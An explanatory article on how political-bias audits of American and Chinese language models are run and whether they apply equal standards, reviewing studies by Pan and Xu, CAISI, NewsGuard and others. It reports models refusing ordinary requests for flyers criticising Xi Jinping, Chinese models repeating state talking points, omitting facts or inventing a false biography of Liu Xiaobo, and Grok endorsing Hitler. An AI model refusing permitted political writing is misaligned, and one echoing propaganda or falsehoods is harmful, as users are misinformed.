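# Symmetric standards for auditing political bias in AI models from rival countries

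## What a political-bias audit of an AI model is

A political-bias audit is a structured test of an AI model's answers, meant to support a claim about the model's political leaning. These audits test large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, which take a written request and return a written reply. Academics, journalists, companies and governments all run them. Many audits test a rival model, one from a country that the auditor's government treats as a competitor or adversary. American tests of Chinese models are the most visible case. A home model is one from the auditor's own country. Whether an audit treats home and rival models alike depends mostly on details of procedure, which are hard to judge without a rough idea of where a model's answers come from.

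### Where the answers come from

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, while an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to make it better at predicting what comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a chat model by training it further on sample conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better. They also train it to decline certain requests. A company that offers the model to the public usually adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and may also add filters to the service.

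A political leaning can enter at any of these points. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three models with open datasets and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents leaned either way, but among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. Political text was even rarer in the post-training data but more lopsided, at more than six to one in one dataset. The researchers then compared the positions in the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The one model family with complete records already leaned the same way before post-training. The researchers did not test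 whether changing the data would change the answers, so the correlation does not establish a cause.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, did change the training data to study the influence of state-controlled media. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, they took an open Meta model with almost no Chinese state media in its training data and trained it further on 6,400 news items that the Chinese state had scripted. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. This is evidence of what such text can do to an old and fairly small model. Its effect on commercial models is harder to establish because their makers don't disclose their training data, though GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, could reproduce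 distinctive phrases from the same media.

Deliberate political bias is more likely to come from post-training. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the version of ChatGLM they tested, a Chinese model that predates the country's 2023 rules on generative AI, declined to answer 10% of the questions. The three Chinese models that came after the rules declined between 32% and 60%. Pan and Xu call this pattern only suggestive, because ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness.

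The system prompt is the easiest layer to change, since a company can rewrite it without retraining the model. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began endorsing Hitler after Musk announced changes to it, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Someone with access only to the chat window could not have told whether new instructions or new training caused this. The difference matters when people download a model and run it themselves. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a restriction in the provider's own service applies only there, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy.

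### One audit, step by step

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, has tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Osmonbekov reports the results.

The audit starts with a question or, in this case, a request for a protest flyer criticising Xi Jinping, China's leader. The board also asked for a flyer criticising Donald Trump. This second request is a mirror question, which applies the same challenge to a rival country. Without it, a refusal to write the Xi flyer would provide almost no evidence of bias, since the model might refuse to write flyers against any head of state.

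The auditor also has to choose what language to write the prompts in and where to send them from. When Waight and colleagues asked Claude Opus the same political questions in Chinese and in English, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time. The board ran its tests from Australia, which was not one of the countries being compared, so the law in the user's location was unlikely to explain a refusal.

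The auditor then collects the model's responses. A model's answer can vary from one attempt to the next, so a single reply is weak evidence. The board made five flyer requests for each leader. Pan and Xu put each of their questions to each model in 100 separate conversations.

Auditors must then classify or score each response. Because there can be thousands, they often use a judge model, a second language model that scores the first one's answers. Liu and colleagues had two AI reviewers code every response, then had two people code a sample of 480 without seeing the AI labels. The human and AI codes agreed at 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pan and Xu used a cruder method to count refusals, which are responses that decline to answer. They searched short replies for stock phrases of apology. To measure accuracy, they marked responses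 against a reference answer, which is a list of claims. A correct reply about Gao Yu, for instance, had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

The score is simple arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five Xi flyers and wrote all five Trump flyers. The last step is to compare these figures with those of other models, and the results differ even among American ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the board's requests for political material about any country. Across the ten models, the average refusal rate was 34% for countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% for freer ones.

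Claude and Llama, both American models, declined requests to criticise the leader of China. If a Chinese model had received the same scores, many readers would have assumed that Beijing's censorship was the cause. Llama's stated reason for one refusal was that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China, which looks more like misplaced caution about foreign law than sympathy for the Communist Party. Readers can't tell from the score alone which explanation is correct. Five requests per leader also provide little evidence for judging any single model.

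### Four things that auditors call bias

The flyer test measures only refusal. Auditors also use "bias" for false statements, for taking a side, and for what an answer leaves out or how it frames the rest. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Refusals are the easiest to count. On Pan and Xu's 145 questions, again in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan declined 60% and DeepSeek about 36%, while no American model declined more than 2.8%. The models date from 2023 and early 2025, so the figures describe a past generation. A high rate may only mean that a model refuses often on any topic. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, where the gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably. The gap would have stayed about the same if the Chinese models simply refused more often on every topic.

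A falsehood is a claim that the record contradicts. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, one Chinese model answered that he was a Japanese scientist with a background in nuclear weapons technology. Falsehood is the least debatable form of bias if the auditor can show that the error is political. The auditor needs to show this because language models also invent biographies for people of no political interest.

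Taking a side is different, because an answer can do it without saying anything false. Several governments have competing claims to islands in the South China Sea, and a model that backs China's claim takes a side, as it would by backing any other claimant. Calling this bias assumes some idea of what a neutral answer would have been. Ceron and colleagues prefer the word "stance" for a consistent opinion of this kind, because people tend to hear "bias" as something that needs correcting.

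Omission and framing are the hardest to catch. When asked about internet censorship, one of the models in Pan and Xu's test left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China, and said that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Each sentence of such an answer might pass a fact-check. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found that the model seldom refused outright but often replaced critical material with official framing. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek released by outside developers no longer refused but kept the official framing, which an audit that counted only refusals would have missed.

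Published figures do not always separate the four. Pan and Xu report that about 22% of DeepSeek's responses were "completely inaccurate", against 6% to 10% for the American models. This category includes any response that fails to convey the key parts of the correct answer, so it covers omissions such as the missing Great Firewall and replies that dispute the question's premise, as well as false statements such as the invented Japanese scientist. Two of the four Chinese models scored about 8%, within the American range. One of them, BaiChuan, had refused more often than any other model in the study.

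### Why the question became urgent

Much of this matters to more than specialists because Chinese models have spread beyond China. Many are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Hugging Face (2026), the main platform for sharing such models, reported in March that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over the previous year and that other developers had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. By August, Alibaba claimed over 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026), which put the 2026 totals for Google and Meta at 418 million and 227 million. Automated systems inflate download counts, so 3 billion downloads represent far fewer than 3 billion users. Still, the models have spread widely, often under other names, because their licences generally do not require a company to disclose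 which model its product uses.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. Committee members worry that a company that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. The Trump administration has considered making firms publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

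Officials had begun testing the models' politics well before that. The July 2025 Reuters report in The Standard was mainly about a memo on a previously unreported joint effort by the State and Commerce Departments. Officials gave Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1, standardised lists of questions in Chinese and English, then scored whether each model engaged with the question and, if so, how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points. The Chinese models' answers matched those talking points significantly more often than American models' answers did, for example on the South China Sea. DeepSeek's answers on sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown frequently praised Beijing's commitment to "stability and social harmony". The memo also reported more signs of censorship in each new version. One State Department official told Reuters that the department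 might eventually publish the results to raise the alarm about a rival's slanted AI. The US government has since published evaluations of Chinese models.

There is little reason to doubt the finding, since Beijing openly polices its models' output and the officials had American models' answers for comparison. But the scale, as Reuters described it, measures only agreement with Beijing's official positions and has no equivalent for Washington's. A model that repeated Washington's position on every dispute would have shown no bias on this scale, and neither would a model with more diffuse American assumptions. Such assumptions seem to be common. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries on two surveys of moral and social values, and all twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.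 The surveys covered values rather than government positions, so the result does not show that any model favours Washington, but it does suggest a leaning that a scale of closeness to Beijing cannot detect.

The officials could also have written matching questions about the conduct of the United States and scored every model on how closely its answers followed the US government's talking points. This would have tested whether American models pass an equivalent of the test that Chinese models failed.

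## What the same standard means, and the case against it

A symmetric standard applies the same definition of bias, tests, scoring and burden of proof to models from the auditor's own country and from a rival country. An auditor can meet one part of this standard and fail another. Some analysts think the standard itself is a mistake when one of the two governments dictates the politics of its country's models.

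### Four kinds of equality

Suppose an American auditor puts 40 questions to one Chinese and one American model. Half are about abuses by the Chinese government and half about comparable abuses by the US government. The auditor counts refusals and gets these invented results:

| | Refusals on China (of 20) | Refusals on the US (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | 6 | 1 |
| American model | 1 | 6 |

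The minimum standard is to ask every model the same questions. An audit that asked only the 20 questions about China would meet this standard, but it would make the Chinese model look six times as evasive as the American one because it would leave out the subjects on which the American model refuses to answer. The State and Commerce Departments' test seems to have met the standard in this way.

The right-hand column comes from mirror questions. Across both columns, the two models behave alike, and each refuses mostly when asked about its own country's government.

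An auditor can ask matching questions and still judge the answers unequally. The same pass mark means that one threshold separates an acceptable result from a biased one for every model. In the table, each model has a gap of five refusals between the two halves. If an auditor fails the Chinese model for any gap above three, but allows the American model six because its maker is still adjusting its safety filters, the Chinese model fails and the American model passes with the same gap. Unequal treatment is easier to miss when it lies in the definition of bias. A one-way measure, such as the two departments' scale of closeness to Beijing, counts only agreement with one country's official positions, so only that agreement can make a model fail, even if the threshold is the same for every model.

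The auditor then has to explain the refusals. The counts alone don't support attributing the Chinese model's six to censorship or the American model's six to an overcautious filter. Under the same burden of proof, the auditor would need equally strong evidence before alleging intent on either side. A leaning can also arise unintentionally. Waight and colleagues got more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese, and American companies have no obvious reason to want that result.

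### What Chinese rules require

The main argument against equal treatment rests on a difference in law. China's primary regulation on generative AI is still the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued by several ministries. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses these services to adhere to "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national values, and forbids content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. Wang (2026) writes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the ban also covers content that damages the national image or undermines national unity, and that in practice developers must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter their models' output.

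The duty has a limit that often matters to auditors. Article 2 of the *Interim Measures* exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the public inside China. A company that runs a public chatbot in Shanghai has to comply there, but on their face the measures do not require it to build the same restrictions into weights it publishes for foreigners to download. The restrictions can still reach products built abroad. Wang cites a finding by the China Media Project, a research group, that a chatbot Ugandan developers built on Alibaba's Qwen 3 repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

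The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, adds technical detail by setting basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended, so it does not by itself bind companies as a law would. Its 2024 predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, from the national technical committee on cybersecurity (TC260), named more than 30 risks. Some, such as copyright infringement and leaks of personal information, would appear on any country's list. Others were specific to China, with guidelines on how to answer questions about the country's political system and history. CSET at Georgetown University, which published an English translation of the current standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), says it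 is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

### What American rules require

The United States places no comparable duty on developers, but it does have rules about the politics of models that the government buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), instructs agency heads to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally encode ideological judgements in them unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

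The order names only one ideology as a dogma to keep out: diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). It also says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace, so a company that sells nothing to a federal agency has no duty under it. A vendor can meet the order's demand to be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

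The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) contains the detailed instructions. Since 11 December 2025, agencies have had to write the two principles into new solicitations for language models. They must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints about biased output. They may ask for more, including the results of tests that use paired prompts on political topics, whether any training took place abroad, and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. The list has no matching question about changes made to satisfy the US government.

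The memo encourages but does not require agencies to apply the principles to national security systems. The requirements also do not cover models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, though the agency should check such models before use. Many Chinese models are available under such licences. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

Agencies were still working out how to apply these requirements in autumn 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) had told its contracting staff in May that agencies must enforce both principles. The Pentagon went further in a 20 October memo, calling compliance mandatory and supplying template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, had softened its wording. Its new clause mostly drops the phrase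 "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans contractors from embedding partisan judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design models that answer factual questions accurately. The government keeps the right to test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend its use at any time.

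These rules may not constrain American vendors much. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the rules let vendors evaluate their own models and require agencies to revise existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation was part of a coalition that complained to the Office of Management and Budget about conspiratorial output from Grok, but Grok stayed in wide federal use.

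Chinese models come under a separate policy. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that the Commerce Department evaluate them for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan gives instructions to federal agencies and places no duty on Chinese developers. By June 2026 the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. American policy thus has vendors document the neutrality of what they sell to the government and has officials test Chinese models for closeness to Beijing. Neither policy calls for measuring how closely a model follows Washington's positions on foreign affairs.

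### Why equal treatment might mislead

In the invented table, both models have a gap of five refusals. The American company could remove its model's refusals next week, and a competitor could already be selling a model without them. In the Oversight Board's test, two American models refused no political requests. A Chinese company that serves the public at home may have no lawful way to remove its model's refusals. Its score reflects a limit that the state maintains and can tighten, while the American score reflects a product decision. Readers can't learn this from two equal numbers, and it may be the most important fact about the two models.

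CNAS makes a broader version of this case. It argues that the most significant risks come from the political system behind the models, in which the Communist Party recognises no independent centres of power and treats AI as a tool of statecraft. It also says that Western researchers have concentrated on American developers and so given Chinese ones "a free pass". On this view, insisting on symmetry adds scrutiny of American models, which already receive plenty. CNAS wants officials to assess Chinese systems by what they can do, whether or not an American system does it better. The same reasoning applies to political bias. A ministry that wants a model to draft briefings on Taiwan needs to know whether the model repeats Beijing's line, and the faults of an American model would not make a Chinese one any safer for that work.

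Mirror questions can imply an equivalence that doesn't exist. For example, an auditor looking for an American counterpart to the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown might choose the 1970 Kent State shootings, in which National Guard soldiers killed four students during a protest against the Vietnam War. Troops fired on demonstrators in both cases, but the Chinese army killed at least hundreds of people, and the state has suppressed discussion of it ever since, whereas American schools teach Kent State. If the American model describes Kent State frankly, an auditor who wants balance may keep looking until some American topic produces an evasive answer, and then report that every country has its taboos. If an audit must match each Chinese fault with an American one, the models will score equally however they answer.

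### What the legal difference justifies

CNAS's argument for absolute measurement holds for the ministry's decision. A one-way measure can support the claim that a particular model repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan, but not the claim that American models are less biased than Chinese ones, because it does not register a leaning towards Washington. If the ministry rejects the Chinese model and buys an American one because it scored lower, it is assuming that the American model is less biased overall, which nobody has measured.

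The difference in law is evidence about causes, so an auditor can give it full weight in judging causes and still use the same test for both models. Suppose the auditor will allege political direction only when at least 90% confident of it. Before the test, knowledge of the law and of the companies puts the auditor's confidence at 80% for the Chinese model and 20% for the American one. Suppose both models then show a gap of five refusals, which is three times as likely with political direction as without it. The odds of direction rise from 4:1 to 12:1 for the Chinese model, or about 92%, and from 1:4 to 3:4 for the American model, or about 43%. The auditor alleges direction only for the Chinese model, although both models faced the same questions, scoring and threshold. An auditor who had also marked the Chinese model's answers more harshly because Chinese law is repressive would have counted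 the law twice.

The law is also a poor guide to how any particular Chinese model behaves. In Pan and Xu's study, two of the four Chinese models gave completely inaccurate answers about as rarely as the American models did. An auditor who treated the legal duty as proof of bias would have missed that difference. The legal position of American models can change too. A government that can suspend a model over "unsolicited ideological content" has some influence on its maker, though far less than a government that can outlaw the content. A test that detects only Beijing's influence would not detect American models drifting towards the views of their largest customer.

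Equal tests do not force a false equivalence, because their results can still differ, as the Oversight Board's higher refusal rate for countries with restrictive speech laws shows. Equal results become likely only when the auditor picks the questions or combines the scores to produce them. Auditors can guard against this by fixing the questions before seeing any answers, publishing the result for each question, and leaving an event unpaired when it has no fair counterpart. These steps don't fully answer the objection. Two events are never equally grave, so a single overall score for each country's models will always rest on some contestable pairings.

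### If no neutral point exists

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, deny that there is a neutral position relative to which an answer could be biased, although everyone in this dispute talks as though there is one. They regard neutrality as itself a cultural and ideological idea, so they set out to map the differences between models without calling any model biased. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study.

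The researchers tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, all with a Wikipedia summary in each of the six official languages of the United Nations. The prompts were plain, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", and each model answered in every one of the six languages it supported. In a new conversation, the researchers gave the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its English description of Snowden, the former contractor who leaked US surveillance secrets, as neutral. The researchers chose this method over political questionnaires because models answer those inconsistently and ordinary users seldom ask a chatbot for its ideology.

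To turn the ratings into political profiles, the team converted them to numbers from 0 to 1 and labelled each person using a set of 61 tags for attitudes such as support for or hostility to the European Union. They averaged the ratings for each tag within each group of models, then subtracted the average across all the groups. A group's result therefore shows only whether it rated a kind of politician higher or lower than the other groups did.

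The results differed by region, mostly as expected. Western models were relatively favourable to people with tags for human rights, equality, minority groups and peace. Russian models were more favourable to people associated with traditional morality and opposition to imperialism. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and were less favourable to several of the groups that Western models favoured. The study also compared how American models in English and Chinese models in Chinese described each person. Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists dominated the list of people whom the American models described more favourably. Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders dominated the list of those whom the Chinese models described more favourably. Because the models differed in both language and origin, this comparison cannot separate the effects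 of the two.

Models from one country also differed among themselves. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people with progressive values, while Grok was more favourable to supporters of national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more international in outlook than Baidu's model, which serves mainly the domestic market. "The American model" and "the Chinese model" are therefore averages, and may not describe any actual product.

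One weakness in the scoring is that each model rated its own descriptions. If two models read the same sentence differently, their scores differ as though they had written different things. The list of people also over-represents the West, especially the United States, and the models date from 2024. The researchers did not try to establish why the models differ.

Buyl and colleagues conclude that regulators should be wary of enforcing neutrality, because governments can abuse such a vague requirement. They would rather companies disclosed the design choices that shape a model's ideology, and regulators prevented a few models from dominating the market. In an interview with Dolan, Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, compares this to press freedom. He says journalism cannot be free of values either, and liberal democracies protect a variety of newspapers instead of imposing one editorial line.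 Executive Order 14319 oddly combines the two approaches, demanding neutrality but accepting disclosure as a way to meet part of the demand. However, the disclosures go to the purchasing agency, and Hickok complains that the public seldom sees them.

As with the press, variety protects readers only where companies are free to differ. Alibaba and Baidu can differ in outlook, but only within the limits that Article 4 sets for every public service in China. Someone who gives up on neutrality altogether can still object to those limits, because the objection concerns the range of models a country permits, not the position of any one model.

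An auditor can compare models on refusals and falsehoods without a neutral point. They can identify a refusal regardless of their view of the question, and the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist is false from every political standpoint. Stance and framing are harder to compare. Suppose a single judge rates the warmth of one model's descriptions at 0.70 on average for American leaders and 0.50 for Chinese leaders, while a second model scores 0.60 and 0.65. The first model is warmer towards the Americans by 0.20 and the second is warmer towards the Chinese by 0.05, so the models differ by 0.25.

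That distance does not depend on anyone's idea of neutrality, but ranking the two models by bias does. If a neutral writer would be equally warm towards both sets of leaders, the first model is more biased, because it is 0.20 from neutral and the second is 0.05. If a neutral writer would be 0.10 warmer towards the Americans, perhaps because voters can remove them, the second model is more biased, because it is 0.15 from neutral and the first is 0.10. An auditor who expects equal warmth in answers to mirror questions is assuming that equal warmth is neutral, and has to defend that assumption before calling either model more biased.

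## How existing audits treat foreign and domestic models

Most published audits of Chinese models put at least some of the same questions to an American or European model, but few do more to make the comparison symmetric. Their questions mostly concern China, and their scores count agreement with Beijing but not with Washington. When American companies audit their own models, they check whether the models treat the American left and right alike, rather than whether they favor the United States. Chinese developers and regulators also use one-way measures, with the Party's position as the correct answer.

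### The US government's scores

The most official results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the U.S. Commerce Department's standards agency. In September 2025, it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks tested performance. On politics, CAISI reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

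This does compare the two countries' models, and it counts only inaccurate or misleading narratives, which is stricter than counting every position Beijing holds. But the four-to-one ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which could be 4% and 1% or 80% and 20%.

CAISI gave percentages when it next tested a model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of Party talking points that a model agrees with in an answer. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic. Its score in Chinese was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI calls the most censored Chinese model it has tested. GPT-5, the only American model in the chart, answered the same questions. CAISI had enlarged its question set and its list of narratives since September, so readers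 can't compare the two sets of scores to tell whether Chinese models are moving closer to Beijing's positions.

CAISI calls these figures censorship results, although they measure agreement with talking points. A model that declined every question would be heavily censored, but under the published definition it might be counted as agreeing with none of them.

Neither of the two published summaries reports a score for American official narratives. To produce one, CAISI would need to list misleading claims that Washington has made, for instance about civilian deaths in its drone strikes or Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, and count how many GPT-5 and Kimi each repeated. Without that count, CAISI's scores measure bias in only one direction and can't show that American models are less biased overall.

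The omission follows from CAISI's instructions. Besides evaluating Chinese models, CAISI has to assess "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI's mission also includes representing US interests abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. This mandate doesn't make the 26% wrong, but it gives CAISI little reason to measure agreement with its own government.

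By 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing political scores in its main assessments of Chinese models. That spring it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and compared the model's cost with that of an American model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers capabilities, security and safeguards (refusals to help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology). Neither assessment reports results on censorship or agreement with Party narratives.

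CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 both contain lessons for a political audit. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them after seeing the results. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, but it reached the American models through cloud services and left their makers' safeguards on for the security and safeguards tests. That may reflect how customers use each model. In a political audit, however, the same setup would compare a Chinese model running alone with an American model plus its maker's filters, and it would miss any filter in the Chinese company's own service.

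### Two missing categories

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines more than agreement with Beijing. The researchers, from Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They chose DeepSeek partly because of its reputation, and cite the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which accuses the model of covert censorship under Chinese law.

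The questions came from 1,200 news stories in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. The team had a language model remove the names, dates and places, so a story about a factory laying off 500 workers would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. This is a good way to find political content that a model adds unprompted, because answering the question doesn't require mentioning China or the United States. Each model answered every question in Simplified Chinese (the mainland's script), Traditional Chinese and English, for a total of 7,200 answers.

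GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then scored the answers for Chinese state propaganda and for anti-US sentiment:

| | DeepSeek-R1: propaganda | o3-mini-high: propaganda | DeepSeek-R1: anti-US | o3-mini-high: anti-US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% | 2.42% | 0% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0% |

The propaganda gap between DeepSeek and the American model, o3-mini-high, is smaller than the paper's framing suggests. In Simplified Chinese, DeepSeek had 82 answers labelled as propaganda and o3-mini-high had 58. In English, DeepSeek had one and o3-mini-high had two. On international relations in Simplified Chinese, the shares were 23.33% for DeepSeek and 16.67% for o3-mini-high. The models differ much more clearly in their anti-US results.

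The two labels also had different thresholds. GPT-4o rated five features of propaganda from 0 to 3, including slogans, emotional symbols and the handling of dissent. A score of 1 on any of them, meaning a slight trace, was enough for the propaganda label. For anti-US sentiment, GPT-4o rated one feature. The paper's main text also sets this threshold at 1, but GPT-4o's instructions required a 2. If GPT-4o followed them, the anti-US count omits mild cases, which would favour DeepSeek.

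Both categories describe leanings that a Chinese model would be expected to have. The study did not count their counterparts, American state propaganda and anti-Chinese sentiment. To measure the first, the team could have looked for American official phrases such as "the rules-based international order", examples that show only American successes, and answers that dismiss criticism of the United States as foreign hostility. To measure the second, it could have looked for answers that use China as the standard example of failure. The team could have scored the same 7,200 answers for both without asking either model anything new.

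This might have mattered in one of the paper's examples. DeepSeek was asked how cultural events could help a regional economy recover. Its answer in Simplified Chinese gave only Chinese success stories, including Beijing's 798 art district, and GPT-4o labelled it propaganda. DeepSeek's English answer cited the South by Southwest festival in Austin and Liverpool's year as European Capital of Culture. It included failures as well as successes, so it might have passed a mirrored test too. Nobody knows how often the English answers to the other 1,199 questions praised America the way this Chinese answer praised China.

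The guidance for GPT-4o also allowed the complete absence of criticism of China to count as a sign of suppressed dissent, but it had no equivalent rule for the United States. None of o3-mini-high's 3,600 answers was labeled anti-US. Under an equivalent rule, a judge would have had to check whether some of them avoided criticism of the United States that the question called for.

### Unequal comparison groups

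NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests models on false claims already in circulation. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports how five Chinese chatbots responded to ten false claims spread by pro-China sources. In English, the chatbots repeated the false claim 40% of the time and gave no answer 20% of the time, and the 60% fail rate counts both. In Mandarin, the fail rate was about 67%.

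NewsGuard tested ten Western chatbots on only two of the ten claims. All ten chatbots debunked the claim that Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, has a mainland Chinese identity card. Only Meta's chatbot repeated the claim that China had seized Sandy Cay, a disputed reef near the Philippines. None of the five Chinese models directly corrected either claim. They called the reef Chinese territory and mostly answered the question about Lai by insisting that Taiwan is part of China.

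The gap on these two claims is large, but they were among the ones the Chinese models handled worst. Across all ten claims, the Chinese models debunked 40% in English, and four of the five corrected a false story about Americans panic-buying Chinese televisions. The article doesn't explain why NewsGuard chose these two claims for the comparison. A fair comparison would put all ten claims to all 15 chatbots.

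NewsGuard also tested the same ten Western products on 15 false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Given that rate, it would be wrong to conclude that Western chatbots are generally good at rejecting foreign propaganda. In both audits, though, the false claims came from an adversary of the United States. A matching set would be false claims that American officials had promoted.

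The audit also does not separate false claims from political positions. The claim about Lai's identity card is false, but "Taiwan is a part of China" is Beijing's position in a sovereignty dispute. NewsGuard's summary lists it among the false claims the models repeated. An auditor who treats a rival's position on sovereignty as a factual error has to treat the home government's positions on sovereignty the same way.

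Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a larger test in September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the results, describes 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and internet censorship. An automatic scorer classified each answer as balanced, repeating the Party line, evasive or a refusal. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers between 17% and 41% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 70% of the time, and the French model Mistral Small 92%. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

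The comparison models give some idea of what is achievable, and Claude scored 70%, so an American origin does not guarantee balance. But the questions covered subjects that are sensitive in China, and there was no equivalent set for the United States or Germany. Aleph Alpha did ask about other countries, to see whether Beijing's views would appear in those answers too. In one answer about censorship in the United States, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced account and ended by defending China's management of the internet. Jarvis AI notes that Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, and so has a commercial interest in finding fault with Chinese competitors.

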